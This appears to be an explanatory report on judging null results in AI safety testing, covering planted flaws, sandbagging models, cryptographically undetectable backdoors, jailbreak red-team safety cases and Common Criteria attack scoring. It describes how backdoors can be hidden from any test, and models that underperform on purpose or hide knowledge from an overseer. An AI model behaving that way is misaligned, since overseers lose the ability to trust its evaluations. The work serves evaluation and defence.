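The usual objection to positive controls is that natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers typically plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces. A natural flaw may develop gradually during ordinary training and leave fewer traces.

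*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily the quirk can be found. The researchers used seven methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that all versions showed their quirk about equally often. They then searched for the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activity. Their success varied greatly with the planting method. Quirks were often harder to find when they had been mixed into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise. They were generally harder still to find in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

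The success rates in *AuditBench* also depended on the planting method. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training can damage a model, so that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation or stops explaining its decisions. They compared a damaged model with an undamaged one, both of which expressed planted false beliefs about baking 71% of the time. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words found traces of the beliefs more often in the undamaged model. They recommend checking that a model with a planted flaw still has its general abilities and writes naturally before using it to judge a search method.

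Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection on a toy task by building the password lock into a small model from the start of its training. Fine-tuning still unlocked the model, but it took two to four times as many examples as unlocking a model locked afterwards.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set out two requirements for a fair test of elicitation. The model must resist easy methods, because success on a model that is easy to elicit knowledge from shows little about harder cases. It must also still have the knowledge it is hiding, or a failure to elicit that knowledge shows nothing about the method. They trained a model to find security flaws in code and report only those that a weaker overseer would have found anyway. They could confirm that it still knew about the others because it often named them in its private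 reasoning.

If natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, the detection rate in a positive control is only an upper limit on q1. Suppose a team finds 80% of planted flaws but would find only 40% of natural ones. If it then fails to find a natural flaw, L is 0.6 rather than 0.2, and the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 38% rather than to 17%. Positive controls are therefore most convincing when the attacker does badly, since a team that misses easy planted flaws can't claim to have ruled out harder natural ones. To support a stronger claim, testers can plant flaws in several ways and use the lowest detection rate. They can also use real flaws that others have already found, if the attacker hasn't heard of them.

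### Backdoors that no test can find

Sometimes someone has planted the flaw and hidden it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a *backdoor*, a secret way to change any decision by slightly altering the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell approvals to customers. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

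One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester without the key can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so no practical number of test inputs will reveal a difference. Someone who read the model's code might still notice the step that checks signatures.

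Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the whole model and its training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, the network calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b))

many times, using different random values of g and b, and combines the results to make a yes-or-no decision. The attacker picks a secret key and chooses the values of g so that adding the key to any input shifts g·x by roughly a half, apart from whole numbers. A shift of a half reverses the sign of a cosine. Adding the key therefore reverses nearly every term at once, and with them the decision.

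The altered values of g look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could tell the altered values from truly random values would solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof that detection will fail therefore depends on the record of failed attempts to solve lattice problems.

If the assumption holds, any efficient test will flag backdoored and clean models at almost exactly the same rate, so a failed search provides almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent. Repeating the search doesn't help, and neither does success on positive controls, because a tester might find ten out of ten ordinary planted backdoors and still have no chance of finding this one.

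Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to some deeper networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. Their method also alters only the random numbers in the first layer, which must compress the input. The more that layer compresses, the closer the statistical distribution of backdoored models gets to that of clean ones. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.01, no test can flag backdoored models more than one percentage point more often than clean ones. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output.

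They also identify a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Anyone can efficiently find small changes to the input that fool the model at least as well as those made with the secret key, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. Their own backdoor gives its owner an advantage because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find an input and a small change to it that fools the model.

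These results don't show that most flaws are undetectable, because a trainer has to plant these backdoors on purpose and the practical constructions cover only certain kinds of network. Researchers have extended the idea to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical. A failed search can still be good evidence against accidental flaws and clumsy sabotage. Against a skilled and dishonest trainer, the client needs a different safeguard, such as supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them.

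### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that training the model a little further may not remove it, because an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers and ordinary further training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise.

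In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a method that comes with a proof in some cases. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some large limit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y reliably without knowing which inputs it gets wrong, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with fresh random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

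The same idea works against a backdoor because the model receives only random-looking inputs, never the one the attacker chose. The attacker can't corrupt the model's answers to many of those inputs without making it visibly inaccurate. But the method works only if the correct answers follow a known pattern that lets us work out one answer from others, and nobody knows such a pattern for most of what language models do. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. They make no assumptions about the model, which may be malicious.

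For sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues recommend a similar approach without a proof. Developers should fine-tune a model on correct answers to the test task whether or not it seems to be sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both their sandbagging models, which auditors had struggled to distinguish from models that weren't sandbagging. Fine-tuning on other material is less reliable, and Finke and colleagues built a model that still sandbags after training on unrelated text. Evaluators therefore need correct answers to the task itself, which they may not have if the model's hidden abilities exceed their own.

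## What do current standards require before a failed attack supports a safety claim?

Testers could plant flaws, hire attackers and raise budgets indefinitely, so someone has to decide when they have tried hard enough. For many security products, such as smartcards, an international evaluation standard called the Common Criteria settles this with a points system. An evaluator scores how difficult each possible attack would be, and the certificate covers resistance only to attacks up to a stated difficulty.

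### Scoring an attack

Under the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds the points to get its *attack potential*.

| Factor | Lowest score | Some steps between | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0: up to a day | 1: up to a week; 4: up to a month; 10: up to three months | 19: more than six months |
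| Expertise | 0: layman | 3: proficient; 6: expert | 8: experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0: public | 3: shared under a confidentiality agreement; 7: limited to certain teams | 11: known to only a few people |
| Window of opportunity | 0: unlimited access | 1: under a day's access; 4: under a month's | 10: a month's access or more |
| Equipment | 0: standard | 4: specialised; 7: custom-made | 9: several custom-made kinds |

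An attack potential below 10 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate and 20 to 24 is High. A product that claims resistance to High attackers fails if any attack scoring 24 or less works.

Suppose an attack takes a month (4 points) and needs an expert (6), confidential documents (3), three weeks' access to the product (4) and specialised equipment (4). The attack scores 21 in total. If it works, a product that claims resistance to High attackers fails, but one that claims resistance only to Moderate attackers passes, even though the evaluator knows how to break it.

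In the official worked example, users log in to a system with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 aren't allowed. The evaluator assumes the user chooses only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible numbers (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 runs). The terminal locks after a sixth wrong guess but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses in each five-minute period, or 60 an hour. On average, the attacker finds the number after 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours.

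An attack lasting between a day and a week scores 1 for time, and this one adds nothing for expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment because it needs none. The official total of 1 implies unlimited access to a terminal, but the access is described as "easy", which should add 1. By the document's own definitions, 42 hours at a terminal is too long for "easy" access and should add 4 instead. All three totals give the same verdict, because the system fails every level if an attack scoring below 10 works.

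For a slightly stronger system, the evaluator's scoring of access could decide the result. If users had to choose six digits, the same calculation would give about 1,260 hours, or 52 days, which scores 7 points for time. An evaluator who considers access unlimited would add no points, and the system would fail every level. An evaluator who decides that the attack needs more than a month's access would add 10, and with 17 points the system could be rated resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

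According to the methodology, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators may estimate the difficulty of an attack without carrying it out in full. The level claimed determines how thoroughly they search for weaknesses. At the lowest level, they look for publicly known ones, while at the highest they work through all the design documents using a planned method. They don't consider weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, so a certificate gives no assurance against a discovery like the one that broke SIKE.

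Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, so a product can pass at the highest level and still have an unnoticed flaw that a layman could exploit in an afternoon.

### Requirements for AI developers

AI has no equivalent points system, but several documents describe what a good test should involve. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers advice on testing safeguards against misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the full argument a hypothetical developer might make.

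| | EU Code | AI Security Institute | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's strength | At least matches the relevant misusers' ability to draw out capabilities | Developer says which attackers it has in mind | More skilled, on average, than a novice |
| Budget | Adequate computing and staff, and usually at least 20 business days | Developer decides | At least the resources of a novice, who has less than $30,000 |
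| Adaptivity | Tests safeguards against jailbreaks or retraining | Accepts red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks | Attackers know as much about the safeguards as real users, or more |
| Retesting | Before release, at chosen trigger points and when risks change | Regularly, on the developer's schedule | Continuously, with problems fixed within a month |

The EU Code addresses several reasons why a model can fail a test of a capability it has. Evaluators should get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and, where appropriate, access to its internal activity and written reasoning. They should also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

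The Code describes the outsiders who might hack into a company as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. It gives no such figures for people who misuse a model, so each company has to decide who those people are and what it would take to match them.

Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. One applies if a company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early. The other applies if the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", which may have reached the market before the Code was published. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore be excused from outside testing because its reference model has no known problems, even if nobody had tested the reference model to the Code's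 standard. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

The AI Security Institute leaves more to the developer. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is sufficient. It also recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence. A developer could follow these steps while testing mainly against a fixed list of old attacks, which would be weak evidence that the safeguards can stop an adaptive attacker. Outside reviewers would have to object to the choice of attacks.

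### A safety case that allows some attacks to succeed

Clymer and colleagues consider a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability. Instead, the developer hires a red team to measure how long it takes to get dangerous answers past the safeguards.

Much of the red-teaming design is meant to keep the red team from failing for reasons other than the strength of the safeguards. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors can't own shares in the company, because shareholders might benefit from a quick release. They can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. They can also submit answers repeatedly and see each score, which makes their task easier than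 a novice's, so their failure is more informative.

During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty. It doesn't actually ban them, because that would leave them less time to attack. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

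The developer then estimates how many attackers the delay would deter. Let Q be the number of useful requests a novice makes each day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A novice who needs r/Q days without safeguards needs

r/Q + E(r)

days with them, and then has the same chance of causing harm.

For example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. Novices make 100 serious attempts a year, of which 40 would last 20 days but only five would last 60. If getting all the answers gives a 10% chance of success, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attempts from 4 a year to 0.5. If 0.2 a year would have happened without any AI, the model with safeguards adds 0.3, and the developer compares the expected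 damage with a limit it set in advance. The safety case can therefore work even if the red team gets past the safeguards every time, as long as this takes longer than nearly all novices would keep trying.

Many more people can look for jailbreaks after release, so the red team keeps working. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it must correct the problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and would be too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

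They also acknowledge that the estimates would be highly uncertain, since many come from expert judgement. They give two reasons to think that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The first is that models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, so this claim needs new evidence. The second reason, that a model with bad goals is unlikely to want to help novices cause large-scale harm, doesn't depend on what models can do.

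### Companies' own rules

Companies also write their own rules and revise them often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, six weeks after Anthropic introduced version 3.3. The policy covers external reviews and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. A reviewer may notice from a report that a test was too weak, but can't try a new attack without access to the model.

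OpenAI rates a model's risk by what the model can do, such as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The ratings define which capabilities evaluators should test for, but don't specify how thoroughly they must test before concluding that a model lacks one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the EU Code's elicitation requirements with what eight developers reported, including OpenAI for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and some weapons-related results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If all five fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds at that task less than about 45% of the time. Knowing how extensively a developer used a technique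 is therefore much more useful than knowing only that the developer used it.

### When two success rates are comparable

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than an old one because attacks on it succeed less often. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for this comparison to be meaningful. First, the two attack success rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers had, what they were allowed to do and how the testers combined repeated attempts. Second, the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately.

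Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that failed the first condition when it compared two attacks on the same Llama 2 model. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first took the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second used a single answer. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

They also tested what repetition alone can achieve. They sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more varied. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, a developer who reports that a sophisticated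 attack failed should also show that simple repetition failed.

Null results can be just as hard to compare. A model that withstands every attack when the attacker gets one try per request could still do very badly when the attacker gets 392.

The choice of requests can violate the second condition. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Counting successful attacks on the other requests exaggerates the danger. A model's refusal to answer harmless questions is also not evidence that it would refuse dangerous ones.

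### A form for reporting failures

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form that developers would complete for each kind of harm before using a null result in a safety case. They would state the threat model, the attack method, what counts as one trial, and the exact numbers of trials and successes. They would also report how closely related the trials were and the upper limit the result places on the harm rate.

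In other entries, developers must report q1, measured on a positive control; q0, or a limit on it; and the resulting likelihood ratio. Before the test begins, they must set the smallest effect they want to detect. They must also state the strongest claim the design supports. If a harm may be too rare for any practical test to rule out, they must say so and explain what other evidence they rely on.

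Most of this requires only better reporting, although measuring q1 may take extra work. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents explained how the trials depended on one another. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 noted that one of the four problem prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled answers, but gave no such figure for the other three.

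Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, a more recent null result, ended without an accepted universal jailbreak. Its published figures would be enough to complete much of the form, but the number of trials is harder to determine. If each of the roughly 183 active participants counts as one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.6% per participant. If participants shared ideas, there would be fewer independent trials and the limit would be higher.

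The most important missing entry is q1, which can't be calculated from these figures. Anthropic could measure it by running a similar contest against a filter with a known gap.

### Should the scale be fixed?

A fixed scale lets a buyer compare two products without studying every test, but it also lets developers design for the score. Under the Common Criteria, an attack that needs 29 days' access scores 4 for opportunity, and one that needs 32 days scores 10. A developer could gain six points by delaying an attacker by three days, which would make little difference to a real criminal.

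Scores can also go out of date. Suppose an attack takes an expert three months with specialised equipment, using public information and unlimited access. It scores 10 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 20, so it threatens only the highest claim. If an AI agent later lets a proficient attacker do the same in a week with the same equipment, the score falls to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the product no longer meets any level. The scale still works, because rescoring the attack shows that the old certificate is out of date.

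The attack-potential scale sometimes has to change with the type of device. Smartcards have their own version, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, updated in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Common Criteria (2025) also published corrections to the 2022 rules. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, explains that the smartcard scale suits internet-connected devices badly because attackers usually reach them remotely, a single attack may spread to very many of them, and manufacturers can often update them.

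The smartcard scale scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out again, and AI testers could do the same. The best attacks from the competition with 1.8 million attempts were hard to find but easy to reuse. A single score for both steps would make those attacks look too difficult for an ordinary criminal.

The EU Code asks for methods that are at least "state of the art" rather than setting fixed scores. This requirement becomes stricter as research improves, but two companies can both claim to meet it after very different tests. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. That may be often enough for general principles, but it would be too slow for a fixed measure of attackers' strength. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to beat the AI Security Institute's hardest network, but within about four months GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every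 completed run.

A workable compromise would be to standardize the report format and set a dated minimum attacker strength for each kind of harm. Regulators could then raise the minimum as attackers improve, while keeping old results comparable with new ones. If developers recorded who attacked, what they knew, how long they spent and how often they found a planted flaw, later readers could judge whether the test was still strong enough.
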